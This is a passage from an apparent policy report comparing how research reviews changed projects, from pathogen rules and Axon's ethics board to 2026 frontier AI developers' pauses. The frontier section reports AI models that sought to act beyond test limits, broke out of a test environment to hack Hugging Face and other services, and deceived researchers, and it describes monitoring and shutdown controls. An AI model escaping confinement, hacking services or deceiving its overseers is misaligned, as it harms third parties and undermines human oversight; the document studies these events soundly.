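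Even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the standard's vague wording will complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a digest of news coverage. ASM called the categories too broad and warned that shutting down the research they cover would weaken the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

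Even an ordinary tuberculosis experiment can be hard to classify under the policy. A laboratory that wants to know why a drug stops working might grow the bacteria with the drug and study the survivors. This makes the bacteria resistant to treatment, which is one of the seven outcomes. Whether the experiment is banned then depends on whether it "could result in significant negative societal consequences", which the policy defines as substantial harm to public health, the economy, agriculture, national security or the environment. A resistant strain that escaped might well cause such harm, but this would be less likely if the strain were weakened or resistant to only one of several drugs. The policy doesn't define the "substantial risk" that separates banned research from research that only needs review.

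The review body exists to settle such cases, but a scientist has to make the first judgment alone or with a local committee. No definition can anticipate every experiment, and the policy does exclude some remote possibilities, because its definition of "has the potential" keeps the 2024 policy's test of a "non-trivial likelihood". Still, a scientist who wrongly declares a project safe risks years without funding, and one who asks for a review may wait months, while dropping the experiment carries no penalty. The botulinum researchers gave up work to avoid a much milder review, so some scientists will probably abandon harmless projects under the new policy.

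### Fewer experiments or less danger

Biology's binding rules have changed researchers' choice of project far more visibly than impact statements have. They have also caused long delays and taken money from research, and some of the people who left were probably doing useful work. These harms are justified only if the rules reduce the chance of an accident or attack, and nobody has directly measured whether they do.

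The best available safety data are reassuring but limited. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories sent the government 727 reports of lost or released select agents and none of theft. They made 3,412 transfers in those years. Morse describes only one of the 88 reported losses as confirmed, a fungus sample that the FBI concluded had been destroyed at a shipping facility. But there is no earlier theft rate for comparison, because before the laws took effect the government probably lacked a complete list of laboratories that held anthrax.

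Restricting access also can't stop every attacker. Someone with microbiology training could isolate many select agents from nature. The FBI identified the culprit in the 2001 letters as Bruce Ivins, who had spent 30 years as a researcher at the Army's infectious disease institute. The government responded in 2012 by requiring continuing checks on people who work with the most dangerous agents, because a background check before hiring does little to stop someone who already has access.

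Meanwhile, increased biodefence funding was bringing more scientists into the field. By the end of 2012, more than 13,000 people had approval to work with select agents. They faced stricter controls than before 2001, but every additional person and laboratory created another opportunity for a mistake. The laws may have made each experiment safer while the funding increased the number of experiments.

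Rules that reduce research can also create dangers. Berger and colleagues found that some veterinary laboratories had stopped testing for select agents because they feared the paperwork and penalties. Stopping these tests could delay the discovery of an outbreak. The number of projects stopped is therefore a poor measure of safety. Preventing one attempt to make a deadly flu virus spread through the air might avert more harm than suspending 40 studies of tuberculosis.

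## Cases from company and university ethics boards

Some technology companies and universities have boards that review individual projects for possible harm. Most of these boards can only advise. Few publish all their recommendations, so nearly all the evidence comes from cases that a board, a company or a critic chose to make public. A well-documented case can show how a review changed a project or failed to, but not how often either happens.

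### Face recognition in police cameras

Axon, the American company that makes the Taser stun weapon, is also the main US supplier of police body cameras. In 2018 it set up an ethics board of outside experts in AI, policing, privacy and civil liberties. The board was to advise Axon, "not to formally approve particular products", according to its *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Axon chose the first members and offered each $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings. It also promised to consult them at the earliest possible stage of new products. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited declined, some because members had to sign confidentiality agreements.

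The board assessed a technology one use at a time. Members described the use, looked for benefits and then harms, and asked whether a different design would improve the balance. They dropped some uses before considering harms because they found no meaningful benefit. The harms they considered included effects on society that an IRB would leave out, such as whether a product would lead to more arrests.

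In 2019 Axon's ethics board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. The technology was less accurate for women, young people and people of colour. The board asked Axon not to develop any product that identifies people by matching their faces to a database. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, replied that the company would not sell such products for its body cameras "at this time", as quoted in Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*.

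Smith promised less than the board had requested, since Axon could still develop the technology. The company had told the board that none of its staff were then building face matching into a product, so the advice may have prevented a project but didn't stop one that was under way. With the board's support, Axon kept working on software that detects faces so that police can blur them before releasing footage.

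Axon might have held back even without a board. The Associated Press reported, in a story carried by Sentinel Colorado, that opposition from civil liberties advocates had helped push Axon and larger technology companies to pause sales of face recognition to police. Axon's rival Motorola Solutions says it could add the technology to its body cameras but has chosen not to use it to identify people proactively, citing its ethical principles. Still, police forces wanted the product, and the board gave Axon a specific recommendation and public reasons to turn those forces down.

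Board members later credited themselves with other changes. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that Axon had withdrawn a new software tool for collecting data from social media. This may be better evidence of influence than the decision on face recognition, because the tool already existed. But the statement gives no details, and the members were judging their own work.

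### The plan for armed drones

The board then spent more than a year on Project ION, a plan to mount Tasers on drones or robots. Axon proposed a small pilot in which police would use a Taser-equipped drone only when it might let them avoid firing a gun. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the pilot.

Board members took seriously the chance that the drones would save lives, according to a summary by the Policing Project, a New York University centre that had provided the board's staff. But they knew that officers had misused Tasers on children, elderly people and people under restraint, and they worried that police would use force more often if they could do it remotely. Axon was willing to accept meaningful safeguards, and the board had drawn up several, including a ban on autonomous weapons and a requirement that local legislators approve the drones. The majority still thought a pilot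 would be irresponsible because some police agencies fail to enforce their own rules.

Later that month, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser drones for schools and other public places, to be used alongside constant AI surveillance. The board had never considered this use. Axon's agreement with the board required the company to consult it first, and the board's chair, Barry Friedman, said he had "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without doing so (The Markup, *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023). Smith defended the announcement as a contribution to the public debate on school safety. On 6 June, nine of the 12 members resigned, and Axon halted the project (MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022).

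Neither the vote nor the private appeals had stopped Smith. The public resignations probably had more effect, although the plan had also drawn wider criticism. Advisory board members can carry out a threat to resign only once, and after these resignations Axon no longer had to answer to the people who knew the project best.

### What Axon has done since

The pause on drones didn't last. At a company conference in early 2023, Smith announced partnerships with several drone companies, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school*. That July, Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. A foundation that held Axon shares asked investors to vote to end the armed-drone work. Axon responded with an estimate that police could have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings, but did not share its analysis when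 The Markup asked. In September 2023, the company said it was still exploring the concept and had no product for sale, so by then the resignations had at most delayed the drones.

In September 2022 Axon replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council led by an Axon executive vice president. Axon calls the council independent, but it sees only "a limited number of early stage products per year", according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*.

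Axon returned to face recognition in December 2025, when about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, began testing body cameras that compared faces with watch lists of roughly 7,000 people. The officers did not see the matches, which trained staff reviewed later. Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, wrote that Axon had continued its laboratory research since 2019 and that the technology had become much more accurate. He also wrote that the new council had provided "insights", and described the trial as research, not a product launch.

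The trial doesn't necessarily contradict the old board's advice, which allowed Axon to reconsider if the technology improved. But the board had also wanted equal accuracy across racial and other groups, evidence of benefits, and open democratic approval before any police force adopted the technology. Axon acknowledged to the Associated Press that poor lighting, distance and camera angle can reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people. Friedman criticised the lack of public debate and said the company should publish its evaluations.

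Edmonton's police commission had reviewed the project without objecting, but Alberta's privacy regulator said it had not approved the trial. The police replied that they had to submit a privacy assessment but did not need permission. They were expected to publish a report before going further, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. In October, Axon (2026) announced a camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models, but did not list face recognition among its features.

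Axon therefore went about six years after the 2019 decision without a field trial. That is a substantial delay, even if the board deserves only part of the credit. But the board could not make the decision permanent, and most of the people who gave the advice had left by the time Axon reconsidered it.

### Google's council of 2019

In March 2019 Google announced an outside board, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, but it ended before it could review anything. Its eight members had no power to block a project and were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning.

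Thousands of Google employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, from the council because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Nine days after announcing the council, Google told the news site Vox that it was ending the council.

The council's supporters could argue that a board on such divisive subjects needs politically diverse members. The petitioners thought that by including James, Google would be endorsing views that endangered people its products might harm. The dispute was about who should advise Google, not about any particular project. The case shows that a company can dissolve its own board within days, but not whether the council's advice would have changed anything.

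### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft employees must report a planned use of AI if it could seriously affect someone's legal position or opportunities in life, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Specialists in the company's Office of Responsible AI then examine the case. Because this review is part of Microsoft's decisions about products and customers, it can lead to conditions that a product team has to meet.

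Microsoft reviewed Custom Neural Voice, a service that creates a synthetic voice almost identical to a real person's. A company could use it to give an automated assistant the voice of a hired actor, but a fraudster could use it to impersonate someone. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote in *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* (2022) that after the review the company restricted who could use the service, defined acceptable uses and added technical checks to help ensure that the speaker had taken part in creating the voice.

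Microsoft still released the technology but changed the conditions for using it. This counts as a change of procedures or release on the scale of changes. Unlike a warning in an impact statement, the restrictions could stop some customers from misusing the service. But the account comes from Microsoft, and it doesn't show what the product team had planned before the review or how many harmful uses the restrictions prevented.

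Microsoft has also turned down sales. In 2019 its president, Brad Smith, said the company had refused to supply face recognition for the cars and body cameras of a California police force, which wanted to scan everyone its officers stopped. Smith feared that errors would lead police to question innocent women and minorities more often. The police force may still have bought a similar system elsewhere. According to Reuters, Smith also said that Microsoft had agreed to provide the technology to a prison, where it expected the more limited setting to reduce the risks.

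### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments. In some, the AI posed as people such as a rape survivor or a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, the researchers also used AI to guess personal details such as a user's age, gender and politics from earlier posts, then tailored the arguments to that person.

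The faculty's ethics committee had reviewed the plan beforehand. According to the university, the committee warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow all the platform's rules. The researchers went ahead without telling participants, on a forum that banned undisclosed AI comments.

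They could do so because the committee's advice was not legally binding. Swiss law requires approval from an official ethics committee for research on human diseases and on how the body is built and functions. Most social science falls outside that law, so universities decide how much power their committees have. The University of Zurich said the researchers were responsible for the project. The forum's moderators also said the team had switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. If so, binding approval of the original plan would have helped little unless the researchers also had to report changes.

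The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, and that people would have behaved differently if they had known about the experiment. Both points have some merit, since people running a malicious campaign would not disclose it either. But the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using posts copied from the same forum, without experimenting on its users. That method could not measure whether the people who wrote the posts changed their minds, but it shows that researchers could have studied part of the question with less deception.

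After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first declined to block publication because it considered that step out of proportion to the harm. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Reddit then threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. The university said the ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments began.

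Withholding the results changed what the researchers released, but they had already deceived people by then. It also kept other scientists from learning whatever the experiment had found. The planned reforms might help catch a similar study earlier, but the committee's advice, though stricter, would not be binding unless the university also gave it the power to stop a project.

### What ethics staff say about ordinary decisions

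Interviews with employees can reveal decisions that never became public scandals. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with people whose job was to bring ethics into product development at technology companies. They struggled to get the attention of colleagues who were working towards a launch date. Companies rewarded progress on numerical targets, but the benefits of avoiding harm were hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also separated ethics staff from the colleagues who knew them and understood their work.

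As a result, employees, especially those from marginalised groups, took personal risks when they raised concerns. A company could have a review process and published principles even though its product teams had little reason to use either. This helps explain how a company can employ people to find harms and still release much the same product.

An earlier interview study, *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021), found that companies commonly acted on ethical problems in response to outside pressure, such as bad publicity. Axon's pause after the resignations fits that pattern. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023), based on 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees, found that ordinary engineers faced similar limits. Many could identify a problem but lacked the power to fix it, or feared for their jobs if they tried.

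These studies describe conditions before the latest growth of the AI industry, and companies have since reorganised many of their ethics teams. Frustrated people may also have been more willing to be interviewed. The interviews identify likely reasons reviews fail, but they can't show what share of concerns a company ignored.

### Which cases become public

The known cases depend heavily on who had a reason to disclose them.

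| Case | Power of the reviewers | Result | Who made the outcome public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axon, face recognition | Advisory | No sale on body cameras; field trial six years later | The board and the company |
| Axon, armed drones | Advisory | Pause after resignations, then further work | Resigning members and the company |
| Google's council | Advisory | None; never met | The company |
| Microsoft, synthetic voices | Part of the company's approval process | Restricted release | The company |
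| Zurich, AI persuasion | Advisory | Experiment went ahead; results withheld later | The forum's moderators |

Each case can disprove a sweeping claim. The voice service shows that a company's review can change a release, and the Zurich experiment shows that researchers can ignore sound advice. But the five cases can't show how often review succeeds, because they aren't a random sample.

Suppose a company reviews 100 projects. The reviewers approve 75 unchanged, quietly obtain changes to 20 and lose public fights over the other five. If outsiders hear about all five fights but only one of the quiet changes, five of the six cases they know about (83%) will be failures. Yet the reviewers succeeded in 20 of the 25 projects they tried to change (80%). If the company instead publicises ten of the changes and keeps the fights secret, its review will appear to succeed every time.

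Quiet approvals are also a problem because they don't make the news unless something goes wrong. Some of the 75 projects may have been harmless, while others may have contained dangers that the reviewers missed. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) puts the number of cases that employees had submitted for sensitive-use review since 2019 at more than 900, including 300 in 2023, but the company has described only a few in any detail.

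Confidentiality can hide a board's most important successes. Axon's AI Ethics Board wanted to see products early because they were easier to change or abandon before the company had spent much money on them. But its members had agreed to keep information about a technology confidential if Axon never brought it to production. The board reported that its discussions appeared to have changed which products Axon developed, but if Axon dropped a product, the members could not say what it was.

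## What frontier developers' own reviews have stopped or changed

Axon and Google recruited outsiders to their boards, but frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, rely mainly on their own staff for review. Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had paused training, shelved a new model and delayed work on the next generation. Conference ethics reviews have seldom produced anything comparable. But the companies chose what to disclose, and several of the decisions followed an accident, so working out what review contributed takes some care.

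### How a company reviews its own models

A frontier developer's review starts from a written safety framework. The framework describes capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could contribute to a disaster, and promises safeguards for each. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promised not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical during development, OpenAI must also add safeguards at that stage, even if it never plans to release the model.

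OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), to meet its legal obligations. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation of the public and loss of control over a model. For most of these risks, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers. The lowest tier for cyberattacks is for models that may offer no more help than public sources, and the highest is for those that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI has no settled tiers for manipulation, which it thinks it can address better by monitoring models after release.

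Before deployment, OpenAI staff run tests that stand in for the dangerous ability, such as a set of hacking exercises. A low score can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has, so OpenAI makes a "holistic" final judgment that also considers other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model. It treats test results as a minimum estimate of a model's ability, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out.

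OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Senior leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The review can therefore bind a research team, because leadership can hold back the team's model, but it is only advisory for leadership. Biology's P3CO review, by contrast, bound the funding agency. Outside experts have no fixed role at OpenAI, which says only that it "may" ask for their input.

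These reviews focused on public release, but a company's staff use a model first, often giving it access to internal computers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, models run in closed environments without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

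OpenAI also argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) that developers should have to document a run's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model receives rewards for success. OpenAI describes it as an aspiration that this document be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

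### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state can therefore enforce a company's safety commitments, but the company still decides what they are. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

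The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, under which they write a framework and give regulators a report on each model. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers. It can also order them to restrict or withdraw a model, a power that California's and New York's laws don't give officials.

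None of these laws requires a developer to get official approval before release. US Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval for advanced models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Two other proposals would also let the government block dangerous models. As of 4 December 2026, none of the three was law. Officials may already have other ways to intervene. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, writes that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June. If so, the withdrawal did not result from Anthropic's own review.

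### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped its own staff from using a model designed to work on one task for a long time. OpenAI said that earlier models would stop and return to the user when they reached the limits of their test environment, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside those limits. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company's tests before internal deployment had missed this behaviour, which OpenAI found by monitoring staff use. OpenAI then allowed limited use again. It changed its procedures because of what the model did after passing its tests.

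A more serious failure followed when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

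OpenAI gave another reason for slowing down. On 7 August it had determined that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to a statement quoted on a page from Rep. Lieu's office. It extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and moved work on the model into more secure environments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by September the company had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra that month.

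The Astra safeguards are the clearest case in which a written threshold changed a developer's work. Before the summer, OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

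OpenAI also now uses its main techniques for making models honest and obedient at more stages of reinforcement learning, and has changed the rewards to discourage unsafe behaviour. These changes probably matter more than the two weeks, because they affect every later model trained this way.

OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The two dated pauses total about 25 days, but they covered different work, so OpenAI as a whole did not stop for that long.

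### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned an October release for GPT-6.1 Astra, which was meant to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn’t quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters attributed that judgment to the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain (2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In internal tests the model had tried to deceive researchers and done things outside its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar's summary of a Wall Street Journal report (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

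This decision changed what OpenAI released, and it was costly because the company had already paid to train the model. It is also the best evidence that testing before release can stop a product. But a company could make the same decision for commercial reasons. Customers who give an AI agent access to their email don't want it to open other applications without permission, and a model that lies about its work may be worth little to them.

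OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* (2026). So customers who had expected a new model in October waited two months at most. If OpenAI retrained GPT-6.1 to correct its behaviour and released the result as GPT-6.2, the tests changed the company's methods as well as the release. If GPT-6.2 was already in development, the tests may only have led OpenAI to skip a version.

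### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, when a model learns from a large body of text and other data. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says Anthropic would use the time mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend.

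*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects that included alignment. For those employees this was a change of project, the deepest level on the scale, but the company still intends to build the model.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round. The wait changes procedures, since researchers can do the same work two weeks later or with an older model in the meantime.

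### How much time the delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay's length (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

The main assumption is that Anthropic's other research and development continues. Its researchers can spend the six weeks improving their training methods and running smaller experiments, then use what they learn when pretraining begins in January. The resulting model may therefore be better than one started in November. Lifland thinks the figure is slightly too low. The figure comes from a simulation, not from observing earlier delays, and nobody can yet check it against events.

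In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's forecasting model to estimate how long waiting periods would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). The table gives both sets of estimates. The waiting periods are assumed to apply throughout the coming period of rapid progress, although Anthropic has committed only to an experiment.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
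|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay of pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
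| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |

A 14-day wait has a larger effect than a six-week delay because it applies again to every new model. Researchers still lose little during each wait because, as Gould and Bostock point out, they can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates rely on the same forecasting model, so any error in it would affect both.

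These figures measure how long a capability is delayed, but not how much safer the delay makes it. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to close a security gap through which a foreign government could have stolen the model, the delay will have been worthwhile even if progress slows by only a day. Even a six-month delay would achieve little if nothing improves in that time.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

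A developer can also make a model less dangerous by changing what it is trained on. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyberattack material from its training data. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

Leaving out the data was a change of methods, and Moonshot accepted a weaker model than it could have built. But the new model was still far better at hacking than the previous version, which had scored 33%, because the general improvement in its abilities outweighed the effect of the missing data. There is no sign that a required review led to the decision.

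Some developers of biological AI models have done something similar. These models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, and scientists use them to predict the effects of mutations or design new molecules. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its DNA model, Evo 2, without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. EvolutionaryScale, which builds protein models, removed viral sequences and those of listed pathogens and toxins from the training data for the public version of ESM3.

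They are exceptions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found safeguards in only 3% of the 375 biological models it checked for *Biology AI Models Are Scaling Rapidly* (2025), or about 11. Many of the others may not need any. A model that predicts how a common enzyme folds is unlikely to help anyone start an epidemic, so the share of risky models with safeguards could be higher than 3%.

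Filtering can also be undone if the developer publishes the weights, as the Arc Institute did with Evo 2. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on the sequences of 110 viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. It also gained a weak ability to recognise mutations that help the virus that causes COVID-19 evade immunity, scoring 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

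The developers who left pathogen data out did so voluntarily, and US biology policy does little to encourage such filtering. The July 2026 ban generally exempts purely computational work, so a university could use federal money to train a model on the genomes of dangerous viruses without the review it would need to alter one of those viruses in a laboratory.

### What caused each decision

| Decision in 2026 | Level of change | Most direct cause |
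|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts staff use of a long-running model | Procedures | Behaviour seen in use |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning in August | Procedures, then methods | The Hugging Face break-in and the warning about Astra |
| OpenAI adds safeguards for Astra | Procedures | The Critical threshold |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Tests before release |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation in September | Procedures | A model's access to the internet |
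| Moonshot removes cyberattack material | Methods | The company's choice |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | Procedures | The company's choice |
| Anthropic moves over 100 staff | Choice of project, for those staff | The company's choice |
| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait | Procedures | The company's choice |

Of these nine decisions, only the Astra safeguards and the shelving of GPT-6.1 came mainly from a review that OpenAI had already committed to. OpenAI cited both the break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons for the August pause, but the break-in alone would probably have forced it to stop and repair its test environments. A framework may still have helped staff argue for a longer pause by giving them agreed terms to use.

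California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the break-in doesn't explain the pauses. The state filed it on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), after both pauses had ended. Fear of a lawsuit could still have contributed to them. The case may make companies more careful, or more reluctant to disclose their mistakes.

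Anthropic's decisions are harder to classify. Amodei said that the delay was not a response to any safety or security incident. In September, however, he had said that two developments persuaded him the industry should slow down, according to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026). One was the break-in at Hugging Face, and the other was that AI systems had begun to help build their successors. An accident at one company may therefore have influenced a chief executive's choice at another. Anthropic decided that its next model needed a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time. That is a kind of review, but the company had set the standard only recently and could presumably have set a lower one.

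Competition discourages developers from pausing. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI has described its own pause of training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Stopping work despite this pressure is better evidence of restraint than adding a paragraph to a paper, but the pressure also makes a long pause less likely.

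### Real restraint or a change of dates

Amodei believes that one company's restraint can influence the others, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says people join Anthropic because of its safety practices and, at his request, tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies, he says, then take more interest in the practices. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who could see problems that the company would rather not publish.

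Some of the evidence from 2026 supports the case for self-review. OpenAI withheld a model that it could have sold, and it accepted that monitoring would take much more computing power. It changed its monitoring within weeks, while the US government took more than three years to replace its 2014 funding pause with a permanent review. An outside regulator would have struggled to act as quickly, because only the company's staff could see what the models were doing during training.

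The sceptics' best evidence is how soon work resumed. OpenAI released its first Critical model within two months of the initial warning and replaced the shelved GPT-6.1 in about the same time. Axios reported in August, in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases, and added, "But neither is stopping." In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considered the 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He assumed that six more generations of Anthropic's model, Claude, would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days of delay, and less if researchers kept making progress with older models.

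The companies can also change the rules they apply to themselves. OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework just as its models approached the highest threshold, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company described this as an extension of its safeguards, and its new monitoring requirements are stricter. But the same process would allow it to relax a threshold that had become burdensome. Outsiders also depend on what a company chooses to reveal. In a passage that Ball quotes, Amodei acknowledges that the Anthropic staff who write its long risk reports "are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

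On the evidence so far, self-review has changed releases and procedures at frontier developers, and sometimes methods, but it has not led any of them to give up building a more capable model. The reviews are meant to make the next model safe enough to build, so this need not count as failure. A delay is useful if the developer must meet a standard before going ahead and would wait longer if it fell short. Anthropic described its delay as "at least" six weeks, which leaves room to extend it. Whether it would do so will become clear if its security or alignment is still not good enough in January.

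## Which features of a review go with real changes

The reviews that led people to drop or replace a project, unlike those that mainly produced new wording, came before the work began, and officials could withhold money or permission. They also dealt with a specific danger, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily, while most AI researchers had to consider any possible effect on society.

The table compares eight regimes. The comparison can suggest which features matter, but it can't isolate the effect of any one of them because there are so few cases and the features vary together. The last column gives the deepest documented change for each regime, even if it happened only once or the review may not have caused it.

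| Regime | When | What reviewers can withhold | Who picks out the work | Check on promises | Deepest change seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS impact statement, 2020 | Finished paper | Nothing for the statement alone | Nobody; all authors must respond | None | Wording |
| ICLR ethics flags | Finished paper | A place at the conference | Peer reviewers | Only for conditional acceptances | Methods |
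| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Before the grant | The grant, if the funder agrees | Nobody; the panel reads every proposal the funder wants to support | None published | Methods; one team planned to replace its main research question |
| Social scientists in laboratories (STIR) | During the research | Nothing | The social scientist | Regular conversations | Methods |
| P3CO review | Before the grant | Federal money | Funding agencies | Terms of the award | Choice of project |
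| Select agent laws | Before anyone holds the pathogen | Legal permission | Officials, through a published list | Registration and background checks | Choice of project |
| Axon's ethics board | Before the product | Nothing | The company | None | Release |
| Frontier developers' own reviews | Mostly before release | The release, if leaders agree | The company's staff | The company's own monitoring | Methods, after an accident |

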